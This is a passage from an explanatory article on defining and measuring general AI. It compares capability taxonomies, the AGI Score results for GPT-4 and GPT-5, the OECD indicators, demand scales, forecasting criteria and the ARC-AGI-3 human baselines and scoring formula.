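| Metacognition | Knowing one's limits, judging how likely one is to be right, noticing errors |
| Executive functions | Planning, suppressing a habit, switching tasks, working memory |
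| Problem solving (composite) | Solving mathematical, spatial and everyday problems, making scientific discoveries |
| Social cognition (composite) | Reading facial expressions, inferring beliefs, negotiating, deceiving |

Burnell and colleagues chose these headings by judgement rather than from a table of correlations, and they hypothesise that the headings cover what a highly general and capable system needs. Choosing by judgement lets a list include abilities before anyone has good tests for them. When the team announced the taxonomy, it offered prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

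### How the two lists differ

Most abilities appear somewhere in both lists, but often at a different level.

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | Own domain | Part of memory |
| Reading and writing | Own domain | Divided between perception and generation |
| Mathematics | Own domain | Part of reasoning and problem solving |
| Working memory | Own domain | Part of executive functions |
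| Speed | Own domain | Not a faculty, but to be measured throughout |
| Attention | No domain | Own faculty |
| Metacognition | No domain | Own faculty |
| Planning and flexibility | Part of on-the-spot reasoning | Part of executive functions |
| Social abilities | Divided among three domains | Own faculty |
| Control of a body | Left out | Part of generation |
| Generating images | Part of visual processing | Left for a later version |

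Whether a list includes attention depends on the method used to draw it up. *How do we measure attention?* points out that CHC has no broad ability of that name and instead mentions attention under fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed, as a property of many mental systems. Experimental psychologists, by contrast, can study attention without comparing people. For example, they can measure how much more slowly someone names the color of the ink when the word "red" is printed in blue. Nearly everyone slows down, so the effect is easy to demonstrate, but people may differ too little or too inconsistently for it to produce a factor. Craig Hedge and colleagues named this the "reliability paradox" in 2018.

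Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues test some of the executive functions that keep behaviour directed towards a goal as part of reasoning. For example, they include the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker must work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. They divide social ability into understanding beliefs (reasoning), recognising emotions in faces (visual processing) and cognitive empathy (general knowledge). They cover metacognition least. They penalise a system for inventing facts, but do not separately test whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

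Hendrycks and colleagues treat speed and mathematics as separate domains because CHC does. People differ consistently in how fast they work and in how much mathematics they know. Burnell and colleagues treat calculation as a form of reasoning, and say that harder mathematics also draws on planning and knowledge. They agree that speed matters, since a self-driving car that recognises a hazard too late is of little use, but note that it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) goes further and suggests that processing speed might have no bearing on an AI system's intelligence.

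These decisions can change how a system is described. Suppose a system excels at mathematics but cannot tell when it is wrong. Mathematics counts as a whole ability on the list by Hendrycks and colleagues, where the weakness barely counts. On DeepMind's list, the weakness affects a whole faculty, while mathematics is only part of two faculties.

### Choices that every list involves

Anyone drawing up a list of abilities has to decide how finely to divide them. Hendrycks and colleagues give memory three of their ten domains. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* uses five broad areas and merges verbal knowledge, hearing and literacy into one. If every domain has equal weight, a system with no memory of any kind would lose 30% of the marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, but only 10% if memory were one of the ten domains. Coarse divisions also make it easier for a good result to hide a bad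 one in the same domain.

Domains inevitably overlap. Understanding a film takes sight, hearing and working memory, and a question about someone's beliefs may need both reasoning and general knowledge. DeepMind acknowledges in an appendix that researchers often classify control of attention as an executive function and that knowledge of oneself could count as ordinary knowledge. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025), which bases its list of ten abilities on CHC, deliberately allows mild overlap because CHC describes abilities as "correlated but separable". Because of this overlap, one weakness can lower several scores. When Hendrycks and colleagues assessed GPT-5, its slow handling of images and sound lowered its marks for speed as well.

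An evaluator can sometimes separate overlapping abilities by looking at how a system fails. Burnell and colleagues give the example of learning and memory. A system has failed to learn if it still recalls old facts but cannot take in a correction, and has failed to remember if it takes in the correction but later loses it.

Nobody can prove that a list of abilities is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive, that its examples are specific to English, and that its knowledge questions cover only some subjects. Burnell and colleagues leave touch, smell and temperature sensing for later, although a system that helps with cooking might need all three. They also expect AI systems to have abilities that people lack, such as perception by LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. An evaluator could look for gaps in a list by giving real jobs to a system that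 had passed every test on it. Repeated failures that the test results don't account for would suggest that the list is missing an ability.

A list may also be based on the assumption that a system thinks in a particular way. Burnell and colleagues aim to judge what a system accomplishes, not how. They therefore avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term, a distinction that comes from the human brain, and ask only how much a system retains, how accurately and for how long. But they define reasoning in a way that depends on method, since "automatic pattern matching" would not usually count. They also include inner thoughts under generation, though they concede that these may be impossible to evaluate.

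Hendrycks and colleagues give more weight than DeepMind does to how a system achieves its results. Many AI systems compensate for their lack of lasting memory by rereading a very long record of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues do not accept this as long-term storage. They call it a "capability contortion", meaning a strength in one area that conceals a weakness in another. Under DeepMind's definition, the same system could earn some credit for memory if it retained the information accurately for long enough.

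Finally, authors have to decide what to leave out. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skill and touch because they want to measure a mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. Yet they include reaction time, which is a little odd because it depends heavily on hardware. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind include control of a body or robot, but don't list creativity as a separate faculty. They argue that the quality of a new idea is subjective and that creativity may just be a feature of intelligent behaviour in general. Tests of flexibility, knowledge and problem solving would capture some of it.

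They also leave out propensities, which are what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do. For example, their list includes the ability to deceive, under social cognition, but not the tendency to deceive, even though that tendency matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to release the system.

### Do human divisions fit machines?

Even a perfect map of human abilities might be a poor map of machine ones. The argument against using CHC runs as follows:

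1. CHC groups abilities by how test scores vary together among people.
2. Which scores vary together depends on why the members of a population differ. People differ in age, health, schooling and inheritance, but all have human brains. AI models differ in size, training data and training method.
3. Scores that go together among people may therefore come apart among AI models, and scores that are unrelated among people may go together.
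4. So a heading that stands for one broad ability in people may cover several unrelated abilities in machines.

A modified version of this argument applies to DeepMind's list. Brain damage can destroy memory for events but leave learned skills intact because the two depend on different parts of the brain, and a language model does not have those parts.

Researchers have made versions of this objection for years. Shane Legg, who later co-wrote DeepMind's taxonomy, and Marcus Hutter warned in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that tests designed for humans rest on assumptions that computers are likely to violate. A person who can solve verbal analogies and continue number sequences can usually do much else, but a computer might contain one program for analogies, another for sequences and nothing more. Chollet wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that existing taxonomies "may at best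 serve as a source of inspiration" for tests of AI.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, put the point in statistical terms. They write a test-taker's score on item *i* as:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the underlying ability, λᵢ is the item's loading on it, αᵢ is a constant for that item, and εᵢ is whatever else affects the score. Comparing two populations requires measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same ξ must have the same distribution of scores, whichever population they come from. An item whose loading is high for people but near zero for AI models is a good measure of ability only in people. Psychologists routinely check for invariance before comparing groups such as native and non-native speakers. Sühr and colleagues want the same check before anyone treats an AI system's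 score on a human test as a measure of a human trait.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human groupings of abilities also apply to language models. The study gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 openly available models from 23 families, and sorted the tasks into working memory, cognitive control, memory for events, social reasoning and metacognition. It then removed one family of models at a time and predicted that family's score on each task from a measure of its general performance on the other 12. If the groups reflected real divisions in the models, adding the scores on other tasks from the same group should have improved the predictions.

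The psychologists' groups reduced the average error by only 3%, and the confidence interval included no improvement. Hou and colleagues also tried all 600,600 ways of sorting the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and about 15% did at least as well as the psychologists' groups. In simulated data with groupings about as strong as those in a human sample, the psychologists' groups nearly always beat at least 95% of the alternatives.

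One of the tasks shows how such a grouping can fail. People who can repeat a long list of digits can normally say a short one backwards. The models repeated nine digits correctly 75% of the time, against 33% for people, but reversed three digits correctly 61% of the time, against 96% for people. The digits stayed visible to the models, so these figures don't measure how much they can hold in memory, but they show that two tasks from the same human test can give opposite impressions of a machine.

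This supports the objection but doesn't prove it. The models did not include the leading commercial systems, and the groups were closer to DeepMind's faculties than to CHC's broad abilities. The human data were limited too. In the sample with the most tasks in common, people's scores appeared to cluster more than the models' did, but the difference could have been chance. Other studies also support the objection. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single dominant factor among language models, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes earlier studies that found two or three, far fewer than the broad abilities in CHC.

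Both teams base their lists on human abilities and don't claim to have discovered how machine minds work. Hendrycks and colleagues use an educated adult as the standard. Such a person can remember yesterday's meeting and rotate a shape mentally, so a system that matches one must do both, whether or not the two abilities are related in machines. The team also tries to test the narrow abilities separately. Burnell and colleagues call their taxonomy a "starting point" and think it likely that some human abilities will prove irrelevant to AI. But they argue that a system that falls behind people in any of the ten faculties has not matched the generality of human intelligence.

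These replies justify using a human list as a checklist, but not testing only some of its items and inferring the rest. That shortcut makes human testing practical. A psychologist can give two or three tests of working memory and infer how a person would do on others, because earlier studies have shown that people's scores on such tests are correlated. An evaluator who does the same with an AI system is assuming a correlation that may not exist. Until someone shows that it does, a system that has just repeated nine digits still needs a separate test of reversing three, with its own line in the results.

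## What counts as meeting each requirement

The language models in the *CogBattery* study reversed three digits correctly 61% of the time. To judge whether that counts as being able to reverse three digits, an evaluator needs criteria as well as a list of abilities. A criterion is the test and pass mark that an evaluator uses to decide whether a system meets a requirement.

Evaluators have written criteria in three main ways. Some specify many small tasks and set a standard for each. Others describe levels of ability, like the grades in music exams, and work out which level a system has reached. A third group names a few difficult feats and waits to see whether any system achieves them.

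### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks. They divide each domain's 10% among narrower abilities, describe what a system must do to earn each share, and add up the shares to get an "AGI Score". These are their criteria for four of the ten domains:

| Domain | Narrower ability | Share | What a system must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction | 2% | Score 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic problems in ordinary language |
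| | Induction | 4% | Find the rule in Raven's matrices, a pattern puzzle, with 2% for puzzles in words and 2% for puzzles in pictures |
| | Working out what others believe | 2% | Score at least 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench |
| | Planning | 1% | Score at least 90% on both Natural Plan, which includes planning trips, and BlocksWorld, which involves stacking blocks |
| | Adaptation | 1% | Make fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test |
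| Working memory | Text | 2% | Repeat a short list, and keep track of changes to one |
| | Sound | 2% | Recognise sounds heard earlier, and repeat a sentence in a different voice |
| | Images and video | 4% | Four tasks, including remembering the layout of a room and answering questions about a film of up to three hours |
| | Several senses at once | 2% | Remember which word went with which picture, and score 85% on a test of tracking images and sounds together |
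| Long-term memory storage | Associations | 4% | For example, put names to faces two days later |
| | Meaning | 3% | For example, explain the plot of a 3,000-word story two days later |
| | Exact recall | 3% | For example, list 10 to 20 words two days later with at least 90% accuracy |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency | 6% | Match a typical well-educated adult on six tasks, such as listing uses for a pencil in a minute |
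| | Avoiding hallucination | 4% | Invent answers to fewer than 5% of the factual questions in SimpleQA, without searching |

The standards for deduction and for inferring other people's beliefs are measured human scores, while the 90% standard for planning is a round number. On Raven's matrices, a system earns half of each 2% for doing better than half of people and all of it for reaching the 90th percentile. For science, it needs the top grade in two of three subjects on Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school students take for university credit. In the speed tests, it only has to match the average well-educated adult, though time it spends "thinking" counts against it.

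The tests of memory storage take the most time. In one of them, the tester introduces several fictional people, each with a name, an age, a job and a hobby. The system then goes through 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The tester then opens a new session, with internet search and other external tools switched off, and asks something like "Who is the botanist?" The session has to be new because a system that could still see the introductions could answer from working memory alone.

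Hendrycks and colleagues scored two models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% | Induction, adaptation |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Everything except text |
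| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% | Hallucination, some kinds of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% | All four parts, especially spatial puzzles and searching a picture |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% | Sounds within words, voice, rhythm, music |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

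GPT-4 scored zero for vision and hearing because it could not take in images or sound at all. GPT-5 could, but less well than people. Visual processing, auditory processing and the parts of working memory that go beyond text accounted for 16 of its 43 missing points. Its trouble with induction may also have come partly from weak visual processing. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a Raven's-style test when they received the puzzles as text instead of pictures. Khoja also co-authored the AGI Score.

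GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage for a different reason. Nothing a user tells it after training changes its parameters. It can reread earlier parts of a session, but each new session starts blank, so it can't remember the botanist. Khoja and Hiscott call this "amnesia" and think lasting memory will need a breakthrough, though they expect ordinary engineering to close most of GPT-5's other gaps. Software can save notes and show them to the model in later sessions, but evaluators disagree about whether that should count as the system's own memory.

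A lost mark doesn't show how close a system came to meeting the requirement. According to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, a benchmark of spatial puzzles. People average 88.9%, and the AGI Score requires more than 80%. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of questions, while the limit is 5%. It failed both requirements but came much closer to meeting the first.

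These results do not describe current systems. In August 2026, the Hendrycks and colleagues website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which dates from 2025. Some of the marks would probably change for newer models. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, an ability that Hendrycks and colleagues link to the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer model scored 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with another, both at its highest reasoning setting. But the criterion for adaptation is the card-sorting test, so strong results on the puzzles make a pass likely but do not establish it.

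### Solving the dataset and solving the task

"Planning" in the table above means working out a series of steps to reach a goal. Natural Plan and BlocksWorld are datasets, fixed collections of items that cover a few kinds of planning. A system might score 95% on both without having solved the task of planning. For example, it might still be unable to plan a dinner for eight in a kitchen with one oven.

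Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat passing a named dataset as necessary but not sufficient for getting the marks. This lets evaluators replace a dataset when a better one appears, without changing the definition of AGI.

Hallucination shows why the rule is needed. A system that answered "I don't know" to every question in SimpleQA would be useless, but its hallucination rate would be 0%, which is below the limit. A sensible grader would refuse the 4% because the system had not shown accurate recall of anything, but could not justify the refusal from the hallucination rate alone.

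However, the appendices don't apply the rule consistently. For some tests, including the Advanced Placement exams, LogiQA and the card-sorting test, Hendrycks and colleagues call a pass "sufficient" subject to "memorization and robustness checks". They suggest rewording the questions or substituting similar ones, but don't specify how large a drop in the score should disqualify a system. If a model scores 88% on LogiQA and 81% on a reworded version, one grader could award the 2% because the model passed the original, while another could withhold it because the model failed the reworded version.

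Other criteria have no numerical threshold, so a tester has to judge whether a synthetic voice sounds natural, whether a conversation flows, and whether a generated picture of a horse with eight legs is good enough. Voice and the generation of images and video are worth 3% each, and GPT-5 received 2% for each. A very strict grader could have given it 0% on both and a generous one the full 3% on each, so its total could have ranged from 53% to 59% even if the graders agreed about everything else.

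Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their tests vary in precision. They expect different people to produce their own estimates, and leave readers to judge whether a grader has been reasonable. Anyone can therefore repeat the assessment in principle, but it takes a lot of work because the grader needs films, music, speech recordings and days' worth of material to put between the two halves of each memory test. Outsiders would also need their own Raven's matrices, because Hendrycks and colleagues keep their two sets private. This helps to keep the puzzles out of training data but prevents anyone else from checking that part of the score exactly.

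### The OECD's five levels

In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its AI Capability Indicators for officials who need to know what AI can do but can't be expected to interpret benchmark scores. Six of the nine indicators cover thinking and communication: language; problem solving; creativity; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. The other three cover vision, the manipulation of objects, and the intelligence of robots.

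Each indicator is a five-level scale. In OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as web page retrieval by Google Search, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The levels between differ in kind as well as in amount, so a system doesn't move from level 2 to level 3 simply by making fewer mistakes on the same tasks.

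Experts rate AI at the highest level on a scale where it performs robustly and reliably. They use benchmark results where available, along with competitions and studies of individual systems, and rely on their own judgement for the rest. Language and vision have had benchmarks for decades, but there are few formal tests of social interaction and creativity. Standard tests often cover the middle levels of a scale, but experts had to estimate performance at some of the higher levels without solid measurements. Those levels matter most to a claim of AGI, and two panels would be most likely to disagree about them.

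The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. But the ratings describe the state of the art across the whole field, including chatbots, robots and specialised programs, so any one system may lack some of the abilities. To test a claim about GPT-6 Astra, someone would have to rate Astra by itself on every scale.

Repeating the exercise is slow because it depends on people. About 30 specialists helped build the scales over five years, and another 25 reviewed them in late 2024. The experts settled the published ratings in November 2024, before GPT-5 existed. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026 and a monthly survey of experts to track abilities that public benchmarks don't cover.

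### Demand scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) also uses levels, but applies them to the test items first. A demand scale rates how much of an ability an item requires, from 0 for none to 5 or more. Of the paper's 18 scales, eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual an item is and how long it takes, both of which can make an item harder without requiring more ability. For example, a question with ten simple additions gives more chances for error than a question with one, but it doesn't require more skill at arithmetic.

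In a well-known question from psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The person answering has to say where Sally will look for it when she comes back. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

To find a system's ability on one scale, an evaluator follows these steps:

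1. Rate every item on all 18 scales.
2. Keep the items on which no other demand is higher than the one of interest, so that a failure is less likely to have some other cause.
3. Work out the system's success rate at each level.
4. Fit a falling S-shaped curve to those rates.
5. Find the level at which the curve passes through 50%. That level is the ability.

In simplified form, the curve is:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

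P is the probability of success, d is the item's demand, a is the system's ability, and k sets how steeply P falls as d rises. When d equals a, the exponent is 0, so P is one half.

An invented system with a logical reasoning ability of 3.5 and a k of 2 would have these success rates:

| Demand level | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 73% | 27% | 5% |

This system should score about 91% on an easy test with 80 items at level 2 and 20 at level 3, and about 9% on a hard test with 20 items at level 4 and 80 at level 5. Depending on the test, a newspaper could report that the system reasons superbly or that it can barely reason, though its ability is 3.5 in both cases. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the research by one of the organisations involved, reports that in practice the same model can score above 90% on reasoning tests with low demands and below 15% on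 more demanding ones.

Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models and 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, 3,785 items were suitable for measuring knowledge of natural science. The model answered 62% of them correctly, and its ability score was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 items would have lowered the percentage to below 40%, but the ability score would have stayed at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not have changed.

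The scales can also explain a failure. A system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item needs 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2, and its strength on the third doesn't help. To test whether demands could predict real results, the researchers trained a simple program on the ratings and on each model's past successes and failures. They then gave the program pairs of items from benchmarks it had not seen, one that the model had got right and one that it had got wrong. The program rated the model more likely to succeed on the item it had got right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

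All this depends on the ratings. The study needed 289,944 of them, one on each of 18 scales for each of 16,108 items, so the researchers had GPT-4o produce them. They checked it against five people who rated a sample of items. The people's agreement with one another averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 depending on the scale, on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is normally considered good. After the five discussed their differences and settled on a joint rating, GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs. That is close, but any consistent difference would affect the results. If another rater placed every item one level lower, the invented system's ability would drop from 3.5 to 2.5 even though the system hadn't changed.

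Repeating the test takes fairly little effort because the ratings can be reused for every new model. A smaller set of items gives almost the same results. The method is less certain beyond the current battery, which covers only text and has few good items at level 5 or above.

An ability of 4.3 means that the system fails half the time at that level. Before counting this as a pass, an evaluator still has to decide which level general intelligence requires and whether succeeding half the time is enough.

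### Lists of feats

At the end of 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They listed ten tasks:

- Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and answer questions about the characters.
- Read a new novel and answer similar questions.
- Write short biographies and obituaries without making anything up.
- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
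- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to someone who isn't an expert.
- Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
- Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, again with little or no help.
- Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
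- Translate any mathematical proof from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

If a panel of judges decides that AI can do eight of them, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice.

Three of the ten tasks (the books, the screenplays and the discoveries) are beyond almost everyone alive. A score of eight requires at least one of them, because there are only seven other tasks. A well-educated adult would therefore fail, and so would most prizewinning novelists, because they can't write 10,000 lines of bug-free code. This supports Forrester's complaint that parts of the list describe superintelligence. Passing would be strong evidence of general ability, but a system that failed might still match the educated adult described by Hendrycks and colleagues.

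The wording also leaves the judges room to disagree. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, the forum user jack action quotes Marcus's comment on the release of GPT-6 Astra that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Within days, OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof. AGI Society notes that Astra had helped put the proof into computer-checkable form. The last task describes that kind of work, but it covers proofs in general, so somebody has to decide how many would be enough. The judges might also have to consider whether the proof itself, which came from a different model, is a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, although there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics.

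The forecasting website Metaculus has a shorter list. One of its long-running questions asks when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. To count, a single system must do all of the following:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it and may send text, images and sound.
- Control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions.
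- Score at least 75% in every subject on MMLU and 90% on average.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.

Several thousand forecasts can refer to the same event only if it is defined fairly exactly, so two of the four conditions are percentages. These leave little room for disagreement, but they treat the dataset as if it were the task. Hendrycks led the creation of both MMLU and APPS, and under his later rule passing either would not be enough. The other two depend much more on people's judgment. Judges in a Turing test vary in skill, and someone must decide whether the finished car is satisfactory. Metaculus accepts a demonstration, a credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote by a committee of three, so the developers could in effect certify their own system.

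Requiring a robot also means treating physical ability as part of intelligence. A language model with no robotic skills could score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, which leaves out physical ability, but it would not meet Metaculus's criteria.

### Choosing between them

The approaches differ in who makes the decision, where people could disagree, and how much work it takes to test another system:

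| Criteria | Who judges | Main room for disagreement | Work needed for another system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Score | Anyone who runs the tests | Tasks without a number, and signs of memorisation | Many tests with text, sound and video, plus days' worth of material for memory |
| AI Capability Indicators | Panels of experts | Higher levels that lack tests | A fresh expert review |
| Demand scales | A language model rates the items, and software works out the abilities | How demanding each item is | One run through the items |
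| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | A panel | Whether work deserves a major prize | New books, films, games, code and discoveries to judge |
| Metaculus's question | A demonstration, the developers or a committee | How hard the Turing test is, and whether the car is satisfactory | Two benchmarks, skilled human judges and a robot |

Testing can be expensive even when scoring is automated. ARC Prize reports that a single evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the harness and how much reasoning the model did. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. An evaluator who wants to repeat each test several times, or test every new release, might have to use fewer tasks.

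The cheapest method isn't always suitable, because each kind of criterion can miss a weakness that another would reveal. For example, an otherwise superhuman system that stores no lasting memories would get an AGI Score of 90%. The OECD's scales cover this weakness under knowledge, learning and memory, but the published rating might not show it if another system remembered better. None of the 18 demand scales covers memory between sessions, so the system's profile could look perfect. The system could also meet Metaculus's criteria, since the Turing test lasts only two hours. It might win Brundage his bet if it could finish the book before the session ended.

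## Human baselines, pass marks and consistency

Many criteria for general intelligence refer to human performance, but not all to the same level. Even the AGI Score requires a 90th-percentile result on some tests and only an average result on others. "Human level" is an incomplete pass mark until an evaluator states which people took the test, under what conditions, which of their results a system must match, and how reliably.

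A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Small changes in the test conditions can change the result. In *HumanVQA* (2026), which tested how well people answer questions about pictures, participants' accuracy was 14 percentage points higher on average when they knew the question while looking at the picture. Human performance is not always the upper limit. On 18 questions, the eleven strongest models all answered correctly, while no more than half of the participants did. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI system's.

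### DeepMind's three-stage protocol

Burnell and colleagues propose a procedure for comparing a system with people on each of their ten faculties:

1. Test the system on a broad set of tasks for every faculty.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. The ten percentages make up its cognitive profile.

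The people in the human baseline should be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States). Burnell and colleagues want to capture the full range of human ability, but they also want to know how a system would handle real situations, which require knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through schooling.

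Suppose that 1,000 such adults and one AI system take tests of three faculties, with these invented results:

| Faculty | System's score | Adults it outperformed | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 82% | 960 | 96th |
| Memory | 90% | 430 | 43rd |
| Attention | 94% | 30 | 3rd |

The system's highest score, 94% on the attention test, was its worst result relative to the human sample, because almost every adult scored higher. Very few adults reached its score of 82% in reasoning. Without the human sample, an evaluator would probably have listed attention among the system's strengths.

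According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median in even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median in all ten faculties matches "at least 50% of the human sample", and one at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in that sample.

The claim about the median is true of each faculty separately, but not of all the faculties together. A system exactly at the median in every faculty outperforms half of the sample in memory and half in reasoning, but not necessarily the same people. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, only one adult in eleven is below the median in all ten faculties, and the rest would each beat the system in at least one. By the same calculation, only one in eleven is above the median in all ten, so most educated adults would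 fail this test of general intelligence.

The 99th percentile is far more demanding. At most 1% of people outperform such a system in any one faculty. Even if a different 1% did so in each of the ten faculties, they would make up only 10% of the sample, so at least 90% of people would not outperform the system in any faculty.

A pass mark at the 99th percentile needs a large sample, because only ten adults in a sample of 1,000 score above it, and only one in a sample of 100. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. They add that any practical sample will probably miss some of the range of human ability, so even a result at the 99th percentile would need further scrutiny. An evaluator also has to combine results from several tasks into one score per faculty, and a different way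 of combining them could change a system's ranking.

### How people took ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 has one of the best-documented human baselines of any AI benchmark, and it shows how much a baseline depends on the details of testing. The benchmark has 135 games, each with several levels, in which players have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. According to ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games in a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each. Sessions lasted 90 minutes. Staff prompted players to finish a game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30.

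Participants received $115 to $140 for the session and another $5 for each game they solved. François Chollet wrote in a Hacker News comment that many of them were unemployed or under-employed, unlike the PhD-holding experts who serve as the baseline for many other benchmarks. ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two people completed every level.

ARC Prize sets the baseline for a level at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed the level, it uses the higher of the two middle counts. Before April 2026, it used the second-best player's count. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a lucky choice early in a level could let one player finish in unusually few actions, which made the old baseline partly a measure of luck.

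A system's score on a level it completes is:

S = min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²)

Here *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the system took. A system that matches the baseline scores 100%, one that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A level the system doesn't complete scores 0. The equation in ARC Prize's paper appears to apply the 1.15 limit before squaring, but *OPINE-World* (2026) says the official scorecards use the version above, and *Tycho* (2026) applies the limit in the same way as that version.

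The score for a game is an average over its levels, weighted by level number because the first levels are mostly tutorials. This score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a system can't make up for an unfinished level by completing the others quickly. The overall score is the average over all games.

In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. A player who completes the first three levels at the baseline pace and then gives up scores 6/21, or 29%. A player who completes the whole game but takes twice as many actions scores 25%. ARC Prize wants to measure how efficiently a player learns, and the squaring gives little credit for trying actions more or less at random, but the result is strange as a measure of who can play the game. The forum user momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that there is no good reason to penalise below-human results so steeply and that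 the score is informative only for systems already close to the baseline.

The squaring also makes scores sensitive to the choice of baseline. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) compared the baselines of 15 games before and after the switch to the median player and found that their total number of actions had risen by 11%. When the baseline for a level rises by 11%, a system that plays as before scores about 24% higher than it did, up to the limit. The switch to the median player does not account for the whole increase in the baselines, because ARC Prize revised the same 15 games at the same time.

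### Why humans can solve 100% and score 48%

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay records that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be true, because humans can be capable of solving every game even if the average tester scores well below 100%.

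"100%" means that at least two people completed each game. No one completed every game, because nobody tried them all; a typical participant tried about nine. In the results ARC Prize published for the 25 public games, all ten people who played r11l completed it, but only two of the 14 who played bp35 did. Across the public games, players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%).

Efficiency explains the rest of the gap. Suppose that ten people try a level and six of them complete it:

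| Player | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 115% |
| 2 | 25 | 115% |
| 3 | 30 | 115% |
| 4 (the baseline) | 40 | 100% |
| 5 | 50 | 64% |
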